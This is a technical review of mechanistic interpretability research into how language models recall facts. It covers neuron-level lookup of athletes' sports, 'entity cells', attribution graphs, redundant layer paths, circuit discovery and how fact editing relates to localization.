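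L5N6045 still leaves most of the lookup unexplained. The model usually recalls baseball without it, and it covers only one of the three sports. MLPs 2 to 4 have also already changed its input, so explaining how it recognises George Brett requires explaining what those layers do to the name. The label "baseball neuron" holds only on a narrow range of text. In news articles, the neuron activated mostly in baseball contexts and sometimes for other sports such as cricket. On Wikipedia, it also activated on "External" in the heading "External Links" and on "goal" in "football goalkeeping". The researchers didn't look into these cases in detail.

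### How the researchers judged the attempt

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that they had "mostly failed" at the ambitious version of their goal, reverse-engineering the five layers. They had ruled out some simple explanations and thought they understood better why the problem was hard. They estimated that the whole project took six to seven months of full-time work, after which they essentially gave up. They came to suspect that this kind of lookup may be fundamentally uninterpretable, but they were far from confident and expected that they hadn't considered many promising methods.

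That caution is reasonable because the two hypotheses came largely from Nanda's intuitions about what the layers might be doing, and many other mechanisms are possible. The researchers also had data on only 1,500 athletes for some 50,000 neurons. A failure under these conditions is weaker evidence against a readable mechanism than if the researchers had tested the neurons on most of the facts those neurons store.

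The team didn't use sparse autoencoders, which break a model's vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They doubted that autoencoders would have solved the problem. A very large one might find a feature for "is Michael Jordan", but that would describe a vector the layers produce, not how their weights produce it. If the features aren't aligned with single neurons, explaining how the weights produce them could require understanding every neuron in the layer.

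Another approach, proposed by a reader, is to retrain the five layers to give one athlete a different sport and see which weights change. Nanda objected that training might leave the old fact in place and override it with a new one in another layer. The changed weights would then show where the new fact was stored rather than the old one.

In a later review of the project, Nanda called the results "fairly negative" and said researchers should pursue other approaches, such as transcoders. He still counted the circuit analysis among the studies of factual recall he trusted most, though he admitted to bias. He also thought the project had taken much longer than it should have and noted that little later work had built on it.

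### Later work with newer tools

A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP layer, trained to imitate the layer's output using features, only a few of which are active at once. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it approximates how the layer turns its input into its output. The Transformer Circuits Thread published an analysis of an 18-layer model on the same prompt, "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", using transcoder features that can each write to several layers. One path led from "plays" and "sport" to features that raise the logits of sports in general. Another led from Jordan's name to features related to basketball. When the researchers suppressed the features for Jordan, the logit for "basketball" changed considerably.

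A feature in layer 1 already identified the pair "Michael Jordan", which is the kind of AND the Google DeepMind team had looked for in single neurons. But other features for the name responded to "Michael" alone, to other celebrities, or to Jordan along with unrelated concepts. One of these responded more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. The researchers described the name's contribution as a complex set of mechanisms, in line with what Nanda and colleagues had found. They analyzed only one athlete, an exceptionally famous one. A transcoder can also reach the right output by a different route from the model's, so the layer-1 feature doesn't prove that the model itself computes the AND in one step.

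*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) examines how early layers join the pieces of a word in twelve language models. In layer 1, a few attention heads carry a weak signal from the preceding token to the word's last token, and the MLP layer then combines it with that token's own vector. Attention and the MLP layer played the same roles for words of two to six tokens. A single direction in the early vectors predicted whether the model would end up with a properly assembled word, with an ROC AUC of 0.94 for words without context and 0.97 in natural text. So joining tokens may have a fairly simple description that applies to many models. But it is a different task from recalling a sport, because a model can combine "Tim" and "Duncan" into a unit without having stored anything about the person.

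Shone and Dunlap (2026) respond most directly to the finding that facts are spread over many neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they look at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it activate. They confirm that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, so they conclude that facts are distributed yet still readable. For example, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B activates for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, which look unrelated, but it adds "John" in both cases.

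L5N6045 also has a readable output, since it raises "baseball" for athletes whatever else activates it. But the Google DeepMind team couldn't explain how the weights select the right names. Similarly, the output of a neuron that adds "John" for two unrelated subjects doesn't show how the model links either subject to that name.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also tried to describe when neurons activate. They had AI agents run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write short descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Most neurons had a single role or a clearly dominant one, and strong activations were both easier to describe and more important to the model. This could explain the odd Wikipedia examples, since a neuron's unrelated activations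 may be weak and have little effect. Nobody has checked this for L5N6045, and the study used general text, not a set of names matched to stored facts.

To measure how many neurons matter at once, Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the parts of each layer that the model had selected for the current token. This left 320 active neurons per layer and raised the loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) used the same limit on the loss as a benchmark for 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. The largest Gemma 3 model, for instance, needed 21.5%, compared with 37.9% for the smallest, but this was still about twenty times as many neurons. An account of what a large model does at a single token may therefore have to include thousands of neurons, even if each has a short description.

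## The view that single neurons give access to what a model knows about an entity

Even when thousands of neurons are active at a token, one may matter far more than the rest for a particular person or place. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues looked for such neurons, which they call entity cells, and found them for many well-known entities in one model. The term alludes to the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds to a single person, such as one's grandmother. Where a model has an entity cell, the first part of lookup, which maps the tokens of a name to the entity it refers to, has a very short description.

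This idea's forerunner is the "knowledge neuron". Dai and colleagues (2022) searched for neurons that matter for one fact, using paraphrases of that fact as prompts. Yona and colleagues instead search for "entity cells" by keeping the entity fixed and varying the attribute. A knowledge neuron might matter only for Barack Obama's birthplace, whereas an entity cell should matter for his birthplace, his wife and his party.

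### How the search works

The search uses short prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". For each prompt, the researchers record the activation of every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. Some neurons are always more active than others, so they subtract the neuron's average over 399 general prompts and divide by its standard deviation on those prompts. The result, z, measures how unusual the activation is for that neuron. Each neuron then gets a stability score across the prompts about the entity:

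S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The neuron with the highest score anywhere in the model becomes the candidate.

A neuron with z = 10 on one prompt and 12 on another has a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 121. A neuron with 20 and 4 has a higher mean, 12, but a standard deviation of 8, so it scores only 18. The score can favor consistency too heavily. Because Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, a fairly weak neuron can score very highly by coincidence. With z = 3.00 and 3.02, for instance, it would score about 900. The researchers acknowledge that using two prompts can make the result for an individual entity unstable.

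They applied the method to seven models from five families, using 200 popular entities from PopQA, a dataset of questions based on Wikidata. Most of their evidence comes from Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers of nearly 19,000 neurons each. In this model, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 99% of the entities, although the score doesn't favour early layers. The two exceptions were "Power" and "Saw", which are also ordinary words.

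The score also doesn't require a candidate neuron to stay inactive for other entities. Nearly every entity had its own neuron, but three pairs shared one: Japan and the Empire of Japan, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy and Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers measured activation at that word, so these neurons may respond to the word rather than the entity. That can't be the general explanation, because Mexico and New Mexico have different neurons. The method also found the same neuron for Paris when its name was in other languages, and the same neuron for the FBI's acronym and full name. Most misspellings and rewordings of "Barack Obama" also led to the same neuron. The results for Paris, the FBI and Obama are strong, but each covers only one entity.

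### Suppressing and activating the cells

A consistent response doesn't show that the model uses the neuron. To test this, the researchers multiplied the candidate neuron's activation by factors decreasing in steps from 1 to −3, and measured how well the model still recalled facts about the entity. On their scale, 1 is normal recall and 0 is roughly what the model achieves with an unfamiliar name. At −3, recall for Obama fell to 0.123, while recall for Donald Trump, the control, fell only to 0.996.

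By this test, 131 of the 200 cells were selective, meaning that suppressing each one substantially harmed recall for its own entity without destabilising the model. Cells for places passed more often (56 of 82) than cells for people (26 of 48). None of the 16 cells in layer 0 passed, possibly because the model has barely begun to combine tokens there.

Yona and colleagues treat this as evidence that the neurons are necessary for recall, but the test is more disruptive than an ordinary ablation. Multiplying by −3 adds three times the opposite of the neuron's normal output, which may also cancel what other neurons have added about Obama. The result shows that the direction the neuron writes matters for recall, but it's less clear that the model would fail if the neuron were simply inactive.

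The second test activates a cell without giving the model the entity's name. The researchers replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?" At the cell's layer, they set the vector at "X" to an average over entities, then set the cell to a value based on its activation for Obama. They counted a trial as a success if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

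The model met this criterion on 109 of the 262 questions about the 131 entities when the question contained the real name. On those 109, the average vector alone succeeded 1.8% of the time, and so did activating another entity's cell. Activating the right cell raised the success rate to 63.3%. One cell was usually as good as several, since 41 of 79 entities passed with one cell and 42 passed with the five top-ranked neurons.

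This is a large effect for one neuron out of more than half a million, and the control with the wrong neuron makes it hard to dismiss. But the conditions were favourable. The average vector already contains whatever entities have in common, so the neuron only has to shift it towards one of them. The researchers also tried nine strengths for each entity and kept the best. The largest moved the neuron 200 times as far from its average as the real name would. They acknowledge that this tuning may inflate the figures. They also note that, because they scored only the first token, the injection might succeed by making words associated with the entity more likely, whatever the question asks.

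### Whether a cell stores facts or only gives access to them

A neuron's output vector is fixed, so an entity cell can only add more or less of that vector, whatever the question. The vector from Obama's cell might contain his attributes directly, or it might only identify him, and later MLP layers would use it to look up the attributes.

The injection test can't distinguish these possibilities, because the later layers run as usual once the cell is active. Researchers could tell them apart by freezing the later MLP layers after activating the cell, much as Meng and colleagues did in causal tracing. If the model still gave the right answer, the cell itself would have supplied the attribute.

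Yona and colleagues favour the second possibility. They compare the cells to a vocabulary of entities and suggest that each one gives access to distributed circuits for facts. Their attempt to edit a fact supports this. To make the model name a different wife for Obama while preserving six other facts about him, they trained a change to the whole vector at the cell's layer instead of adjusting the cell. Adjusting a single activation can't change one fact separately, because it raises or lowers the model's access to everything about Obama at once.

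If these neurons only give access to an entity's attributes, the attributes themselves are still stored somewhere in the later layers. Suppose a model recalls the same 20 attributes for each of 1,000 people. With one neuron per person and one extraction procedure per attribute, 1,020 components would be enough to select any of the 20,000 facts. But the model would still have to store 20,000 answers, and the neurons wouldn't make that store any easier to describe.

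### Weaker results in other models

Training Qwen2.5-7B further to follow instructions changed little. The top neuron stayed the same for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 neurons passed the suppression test. In the newer Qwen3-8B, the candidate neurons were still in early layers, but only 42 entities passed the filters for the injection test, and suppression was less selective.

The table compares Qwen2.5-7B with the four models from other families. For this comparison, the researchers injected up to five cells. An entity passed if the answer's probability was at least 30% of its value with the real name and clearly exceeded both controls.

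| Model | Passed suppression, of 200 | Of those, passed injection |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In Llama and Mistral, only five entities out of 200 passed both tests. OLMo did better, but suppressing its Obama cell also harmed recall for the control. The candidates in these four models also tended to be in deeper layers and more spread out. Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data might explain why the cells are easier to find in Qwen. Their method ranks neurons one at a time, so it could also miss entities that other models identify by several neurons together. The strong claim currently rests on one model and its instruction-tuned version.

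### Circuits made of neurons

Other researchers have asked how many neurons a circuit needs, without assuming that any neuron belongs to one entity. Much work on circuits uses features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to convert each of a model's vectors into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstruct the vector from that list. Each place in the list is a feature with its own direction, and the reconstruction adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength. Researchers hope that a feature represents one concept even where neurons mix several. The reconstruction is never exact, so a circuit made of features also needs an error term that researchers can't interpret.

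Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits made of neurons can be equally small. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons accounted for almost all of the model's preference for the right verb form, such as "are" after "The parents". Earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage because they used the output of the MLP layer, which mixes the contributions of individual neurons together. Using the neurons' own activations made circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap. But verb agreement follows a rule, so this result doesn't show that a circuit for memorised facts would be as small.

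The researchers' factual test used 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires two facts in sequence. For this question, 257 neurons had an estimated influence above their threshold. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including Dallas, Texas and "say a capital". Changing the activations in any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states.

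The Dallas group contains two neurons, one that responds mainly to Houston and one that responds to various places in Texas, so neither looks like an entity cell for Dallas. Qwen2.5-7B had a Dallas cell that passed the suppression test, but Llama may identify the city through a combination of broader neurons. That would fit Llama's poor results in the search for entity cells. The researchers selected the group by hand, though, and one of the other 234 neurons could still be specific to Dallas.

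A neuron in the "say a capital" group had a more general role. Arora and colleagues switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions by changing this neuron's activation. A shared neuron like this helps make the extraction of capitals compact, but it doesn't contain the link between Texas and Austin. The researchers also acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

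### What readable neurons would mean for lookup

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata makes a broader case for studying neurons directly, presented as a working hypothesis. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata offers this only as a rough guide, because it depends on how far one counts weak activations and what one accepts as a single job.

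Two of the essay's examples resemble entity cells. One neuron responds to Donald Trump and, more weakly, to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata's explanation for such mixtures, an alternative to superposition, is that a neuron that detects one thing extends to related things during training. In image models, Cammarata found that smaller networks used coarser categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had neurons for specific cars.

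If language models treat entities in the same way, famous people might have their own neurons while lesser-known people share neurons for broader groups. Llama's neurons for Houston and for places in Texas are consistent with this. But a neuron for a broad group isn't enough to identify which member a prompt names. The model would have to combine several such neurons to recognise Tim Duncan, and then link that combination to basketball. The Google DeepMind team failed to explain a step of this kind, and labelling the individual neurons wouldn't explain it either.

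Shone and Dunlap provide better evidence on the output side. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases, and that its output means roughly the same thing across most layers. They also found that a model usually gets a fact wrong only when many neurons change, which seems to conflict with the large effect of suppressing Obama's cell. The choice of model may explain the difference, since their "John" neuron comes from Llama 3.1 8B, where few entity cells passed both tests. The intervention may also matter, because switching a neuron off is milder than reversing and tripling its output.

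### What attribution graphs show for recall

An attribution graph uses learned features instead of neurons to trace how a model reaches one answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a transcoder with 30 million features to replace all the MLP layers. Each node in a prompt's graph is an active feature, and each edge is the influence of one feature on another. The researchers removed nodes and edges with little influence and grouped related features by hand.

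For the question about Dallas, they found a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside a shortcut that skips Texas. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". At least for this prompt, then, one state's features can be swapped for another's as input to whatever finds the capital.

The Transformer Circuits Thread's graph of how the 18-layer model recalls Michael Jordan's sport shows two largely parallel paths, one from his name and one from "plays" and "sport", as the additive account predicts. Suppressing either the Jordan features or the sport features had a comparatively small effect on the other group. The basketball-related features also lowered the logit for "football".

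Lindsey and colleagues compared how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles questions about Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't recognise. When a user asks a question, features that lead the model to decline to answer are active by default. Jordan's name activates features for known entities, which suppress the default features, but Batkin's name doesn't activate the known-entity features enough to do this. When the researchers activated them artificially, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Several of the known-entity features were also weakly active when the model credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a paper he hadn't written.

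So the model can register a name as familiar without having the requested fact, and it uses some of the same features for different people. The injection results may also have another explanation: an entity cell could work merely by marking the placeholder as familiar. The control with the wrong cell counts against this, because another famous entity's cell should also signal familiarity, yet it almost never produced the right answer.

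Attribution graphs leave much of the computation unexplained. Researchers can't interpret the graphs' error nodes, which represent the difference between the transcoder's output and that of the real MLP layers. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why a head reads from "Jordan". Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. Even for these, they say they captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In the Jordan and Batkin experiments, they had to change features by large amounts relative to the features' normal activations, which suggests they had found only part of the circuit.

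### Famous entities and everyone else

The athlete study found no sign of a neuron that matters for everything about Michael Jordan, since the neurons behind nine facts about him overlapped very little. That result is hard to compare directly with the entity cells because the Google DeepMind team studied Pythia-2.8B, which Yona and colleagues didn't test, and replaced activations with averages instead of reversing them. They also looked only at MLP layers 2 to 6, while nearly a third of the selective cells in Qwen2.5-7B are in layer 1. Michael Jordan isn't among the 200 entities. "Jordan" appears only as the country, and its cell failed the suppression test.

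Both findings could also be true of the same model. A neuron dedicated to one name is more useful if the name is common in the training text, as "Obama" and "Paris" are, than if it belongs to an athlete with a short career. Layers 0 to 5 of Qwen2.5-7B have about 114,000 neurons, so a model that recognised more names than that couldn't give each its own neuron there, even if those neurons did nothing else. Lesser-known people would have to share neurons, as the Google DeepMind team assumed for its athletes. Researchers could test this by running the same search on increasingly obscure entities. So far the search has covered only popular ones, and about a third of those had no selective neuron.

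The entity cell for Obama helps with many questions about him, while L16H20, an attention head in Pythia, extracts one attribute for many athletes. Entity cells therefore make the circuit for each entity smaller, but the circuits still differ between entities. The 131 entities that passed the suppression test have 129 different cells, and knowing Obama's cell doesn't help a researcher predict Paris's.

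## Whether different facts pass through the same parts of a model

Facts about Obama and Paris could start from different neurons and still pass through the same layers and attention heads. A model could also have several circuits for recalling a single fact, so two facts whose known circuits differ might still share one that nobody has found.

### The fewest layers a name has to pass through

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that has to process a subject's name before a model can complete a prompt about the subject. They studied Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). For each model, they used 2,000 CounterFact prompts that the model completed correctly with a single token.

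One of their prompts is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". They first find how early processing of the name can stop. They "lock" the name by copying the vectors at "Angela Merkel" from the output of one layer into every higher layer, so the name gets no further processing while the rest of the prompt runs as usual. If they lock it too early, the model predicts a generic word such as "The". The lowest layer at which the model still answers "German" marks the end of the path. This is layer 9 in their illustration.

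They then use an operation called "isolate" to find which layers the name can skip before its processing ends. This requires a second prompt with a different answer, such as "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". The layers that aren't skipped form a path, and each one processes Merkel's vectors as output by the previous layer on the path. Every skipped layer gets Gates's vectors instead, so later tokens can't pick up anything about Merkel from it. The search starts at the embedding and tries the longest jumps first. A jump to layer 5 fails because the model then answers "English", but a jump to layer 4 preserves "German". From layer 4, the longest jump that works leads to layer 8, and the search continues until the name needs no more processing.

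The researchers also searched without requiring the path to end at the layer they had found with lock, and often got a different, deeper path. The table gives averages for both kinds of path, counting the embedding as one step.

| | Llama, main path | Llama, alternative | Qwen, main path | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Length | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Last layer | 4.6 | 13.9 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
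| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

No single layer is enough for most facts, which counts against the idea that a model stores each fact in one place. The evidence for skipping is more mixed, since 78.6% of the main paths in Qwen skip at least one layer but only 33.1% of those in Llama do. For most facts in Llama, the name goes through the first few layers in order, much as the three-step account predicts. The search is also greedy, taking the longest available jump at each step, so it can miss a path that starts with a shorter jump but needs fewer layers overall.

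The vector at the end of a path is necessary but often not sufficient. When Hochman and colleagues replaced it and everything above it with Gates's vectors, the model lost the correct answer in more than 99% of cases. But when they supplied only this final vector and used Gates's vectors in all the layers below, the model still failed in 44.5% of cases in Llama and 56% in Qwen. So later tokens must also read the name's vectors at earlier layers. In about 15% of paths, they need correct information from layer 0, before the model should have been able to look up the attribute. This makes it harder to treat the early layers as a table that provides one finished vector for each name.

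The researchers also tested whether the vectors on a path identify the person. They inserted the vectors into another prompt, designed to make the model name and describe an entity. Llama reproduced the full name for only 12.9% of main paths, and Qwen for 9.1%. A model can apparently recall Merkel's language even when this method can't recover her name from any vector on the path, although another method might find her identity there.

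### More than one route to the same answer

The search found an alternative path for 80.1% of facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. Hochman and colleagues also joined the beginning of a fact's main path to the end of its alternative. At least one such hybrid worked for 35.4% of prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen. Different sequences of layers can therefore recall the same fact. There are probably more working paths than the search found, since it covered only two kinds.

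It is less clear that the model uses the alternative paths when nobody intervenes, and the researchers acknowledge that these could be unused remnants of training. Their location also depends on the test. When the skipped layers received the output of the last path layer instead of Gates's vectors, the main paths hardly changed, but the alternatives ended about four layers later in Llama and three later in Qwen. The main paths are therefore better evidence of how the models normally recall facts.

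In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar redundancy in the connections between components. Their main task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. They trained a search to select a small set of connections in GPT-2 that can do the task when all other connections carry zeros. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing those connections. The two resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both gave the right name every time, but they shared only 96 connections. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. On the other tasks, which test grammar and code, the shared connections made up 5–11% of the two circuits combined.

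None of these tasks requires a model to recall a fact, and the name task only requires it to copy a word from the prompt. GPT-2 also may not have two independent mechanisms for the name task. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit, the remaining model still contained about 93% of the second circuit's connections, but it chose the right name only 46% of the time. The second circuit works on its own, yet it doesn't take over when the first is removed from the model. Even so, if two searches on the same task can return nearly separate circuits, then finding separate circuits for Jordan and Ruth doesn't prove that the model recalls their sports differently.

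### Components that serve one relation or many

Hochman and colleagues compared the paths of relations for which they had at least 50 prompts. The paths tended to run through somewhat different layers for each relation. Broad relations, such as the continent a place is on, sometimes needed fewer layers than specific ones, such as a company's headquarters. But the ranking of relations by path length differed between the two models and between main and alternative paths, so path length doesn't seem to be a stable property of a relation.

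Layers are also a coarse unit for measuring what facts share. If most of Llama's paths run through the first five or so layers, any two facts will share most of their layers, even if they depend on different neurons.

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) classified attention heads, which are smaller units, by how widely a model uses them. They examined OLMo-7B, which has 1,024 heads and 32 MLP layers, at 40 points during training and again at the end. They used 160 facts from ten relations, written as sentences such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa". For each token, they traced the largest contributions to the model's prediction backwards through the network and recorded which components were involved.

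A general head was involved in predicting more than 10% of all tokens, averaged over the sentences. A relation head was not general but was involved in more than 10% of the answers for some relation. A fact head passed the threshold only for individual answers. During training, general heads increased from 94 to 233, relation heads from 8 to 78, and fact heads from 11 to 99. A few other heads were specific to entities, and nearly 60% of all heads had no role by the end.

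OLMo seems to use a mixture of shared and specialised heads, but these labels are loosely defined. The relation for sports has only 12 facts, so a head involved in just two of them can count as a relation head, even if it also serves other relations. The tracing method measures the size of contributions without removing any component, so it doesn't show that a fact depends on its fact heads.

The fact heads were also unstable. The set in the last snapshot before the end of training had an overlap of only 0.2 with the set in the final model, where 1 means identical. The snapshot came after 838 billion tokens of training and the final model after about 2.7 trillion, so the turnover was not necessarily rapid.

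MLP layers looked much more general than heads. All 32 contributed to the answers, and most counted as general even though Hakimi and colleagues raised the threshold for MLP layers to 90%. They point out that this may be an artefact of treating a whole layer as one component, since a layer with thousands of specialised neurons would look general if each token activated a few of them.

### Circuits for whole relations

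Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for a circuit for each of 14 relations in GPT-2 Medium. They set connections to zero one at a time and discarded those whose removal barely lowered the probability of the right answer. The circuits for factual relations ranged from 92 connections, for a person's native language, to 451, for capital cities. The largest circuit, for antonyms, had 573. Each circuit contained less than a tenth of the model's connections.

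The researchers counted an answer as correct if it was among the ten most likely tokens. On facts they had used to find the circuits, the full model scored 98% on average and the circuits alone scored 73%. On other facts from the same relations, the model scored 44% and the circuits 47%. The circuit for the languages of countries scored 75% on these new facts, compared with 16% for the full model.

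Yao and colleagues suggest that the circuit removed noise that other parts of the model had been adding. But a circuit could also often place the right language in the top ten by raising the scores of all common languages, without containing any information about the country. A better test is a relation in which every subject has a different answer, such as capital cities. The capital cities circuit recalled every fact used to find it and none of the new ones, but the full model also failed on all the new ones, so the test couldn't show whether the circuit generalises.

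Yao and colleagues found that the circuits for different relations shared some parts. A few heads appeared in the circuits for several relations, and about 70% of the components in the circuit linking superheroes to the people behind them also appeared in the circuit for the reverse relation. They also looked at questions that combine two facts, such as the official currency of a person's home country. The circuit for the combined question contained 83% of the components needed for the first fact and 70% of those needed for the second, and 63% and 45% of the connections, respectively.

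These facts are closely related, so some sharing is unsurprising. To show that the overlap is high, the researchers would also have to measure it for unrelated facts. Circuits that include most of a model's MLP layers will share many components whatever they do. This may be why the overlap falls when the researchers count connections instead of components.

### How an average circuit can fit no single fact

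Each of these relation circuits comes from a pool of facts. A search that pools prompts typically estimates each connection's importance on every prompt, averages the estimates, and keeps the connections with the highest averages. This works well if the model uses the same mechanism for all the prompts but can be misleading if it doesn't.

Suppose recalling an athlete's sport requires two connections: one shared by all athletes, with an importance of 0.4, and one private to that athlete, with an importance of 0.9. Across three athletes, the shared connection averages 0.4 and each private one averages 0.3. If researchers keep every connection that averages above 0.25, the circuit has four connections, twice as many as any athlete needs. Across 100 athletes, each private connection averages only 0.009 and is dropped. The circuit then looks compact because only the shared connection remains,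 but it can't recall any athlete's sport.

*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) showed that real searches can merge mechanisms in this way. Its four tasks were completing sentences with the right name, tracking which object is in which box, adding numbers, and continuing repeated sequences, so it did not test factual recall. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition, where 1 means it matches the full model, but −0.17 on the box task. The circuit for the box task scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition.

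When the researchers searched on an equal mixture of the two tasks, they got one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. It mostly combined the two separate circuits. Of its connections, 28% appeared in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, and 2% in neither. Anyone who saw only the high scores could easily have taken it for one mechanism that does both tasks.

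The same problem can arise within a task. Rai and colleagues made variants of each task, for instance by changing the sentence structure or the number of people, and tested whether the circuit for one variant worked on another. Of 136 pairs of circuits, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. The number of connections two circuits shared was a poor predictor of whether they transferred. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer at all.

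They propose grouping prompts by which connections matter for each one, then searching for a circuit within each group. The grouping separated different tasks cleanly. It also mostly separated the seven pairs of variants whose circuits didn't transfer, but for the remaining pairs it was not consistently better than random groups. For factual recall, the same method could show whether facts group by relation, by type of subject, or not at all.

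### Why facts can be edited where tracing does not find them

If each fact had a definite location, researchers should be able to change it most easily there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they used causal tracing to measure how much of the right answer's probability returned when they restored the MLP outputs around a given layer. They then edited the fact at nine layers, one at a time. Their main editing method was ROME, which Meng and colleagues had developed based on their own causal tracing results. ROME changes one MLP weight matrix so that the subject leads to a new attribute. They scored each edit by the increase in the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase.

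Facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer were generally no easier to edit there, although they should be if tracing shows where to edit. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and editing score was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing scores, and adding the tracing results for each fact raised this to 94.8%.

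One reason for the weak relationship is that ROME worked at almost every layer tested. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, which leaves little variation between facts to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening one the model already recalled. Tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation. It was most useful when the researchers added noise to the subject and trained the model to give the right answer anyway, which closely imitates the tracing procedure but has little practical use.

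They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information accumulated at other layers. On this view, many layers could store a given fact, and some of them happen to do so. In an example that fits this idea, Yao and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 Medium output "Intel" as the creator of the Platform Controller Hub. Before the edit, an attention head copied "controller" from the subject to the end of the prompt, and afterwards it copied "Intel". The edited model also output "Intel" as the creator of Windows Server. The edit seems to have added a strong new signal that existing heads carried forward, without necessarily changing what the model had already stored.

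Hochman and colleagues offer another explanation. If a model must process a name in several steps before it can recall an attribute, changing any of those steps could change the answer, even if the fact is stored elsewhere. This would explain why the best layer to edit needn't be the one that tracing picks. They haven't tested the idea by editing facts, and it doesn't easily explain why edits in late layers work. The main paths end on average at about layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen, while ROME still worked at layer 25 of 28 in GPT-J. GPT-J may have longer paths, but an edit after the last necessary step can't work by changing one of the steps. If edits instead override the result, that could explain both early and late ones. Researchers could compare the two explanations by editing the same facts at layers on their paths and at layers their paths skip.

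Both explanations imply that a successful edit is poor evidence of where a model originally stored a fact. So successfully editing facts about Merkel and Gates at the same layer doesn't show that the model stores or recalls them there.

### The measurement that would settle the question

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, provide a good template for measuring what facts share, although they studied tasks instead of individual facts. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they found a separate circuit made up of the 10% of components with the largest estimated effect. They defined the circuit for the whole task as every component that appeared in at least half of these circuits, then measured how much of a typical example's circuit belonged to it. They also removed each task's circuit to see whether this harmed that task more than the others, and compared the damage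 with that from removing the same number and type of components at random.

The results depended almost entirely on the size of the components. When the components were whole attention heads and MLP layers, 89% of a typical example's circuit belonged to the task's shared circuit, but removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by just 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. When they were individual neurons, 4% of a typical example's circuit was shared, and removing a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by 29 points more than removing another task's. A second method of estimating importance gave the same contrast.

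The six tasks ranged from addition and logic to multiple-choice science questions. The science questions draw on stored knowledge, but none of the tasks consists of completing a single fact. If factual recall follows the same pattern, all facts will appear to share whole layers because the model needs those layers for nearly everything, and even similar facts will appear to use different neurons.

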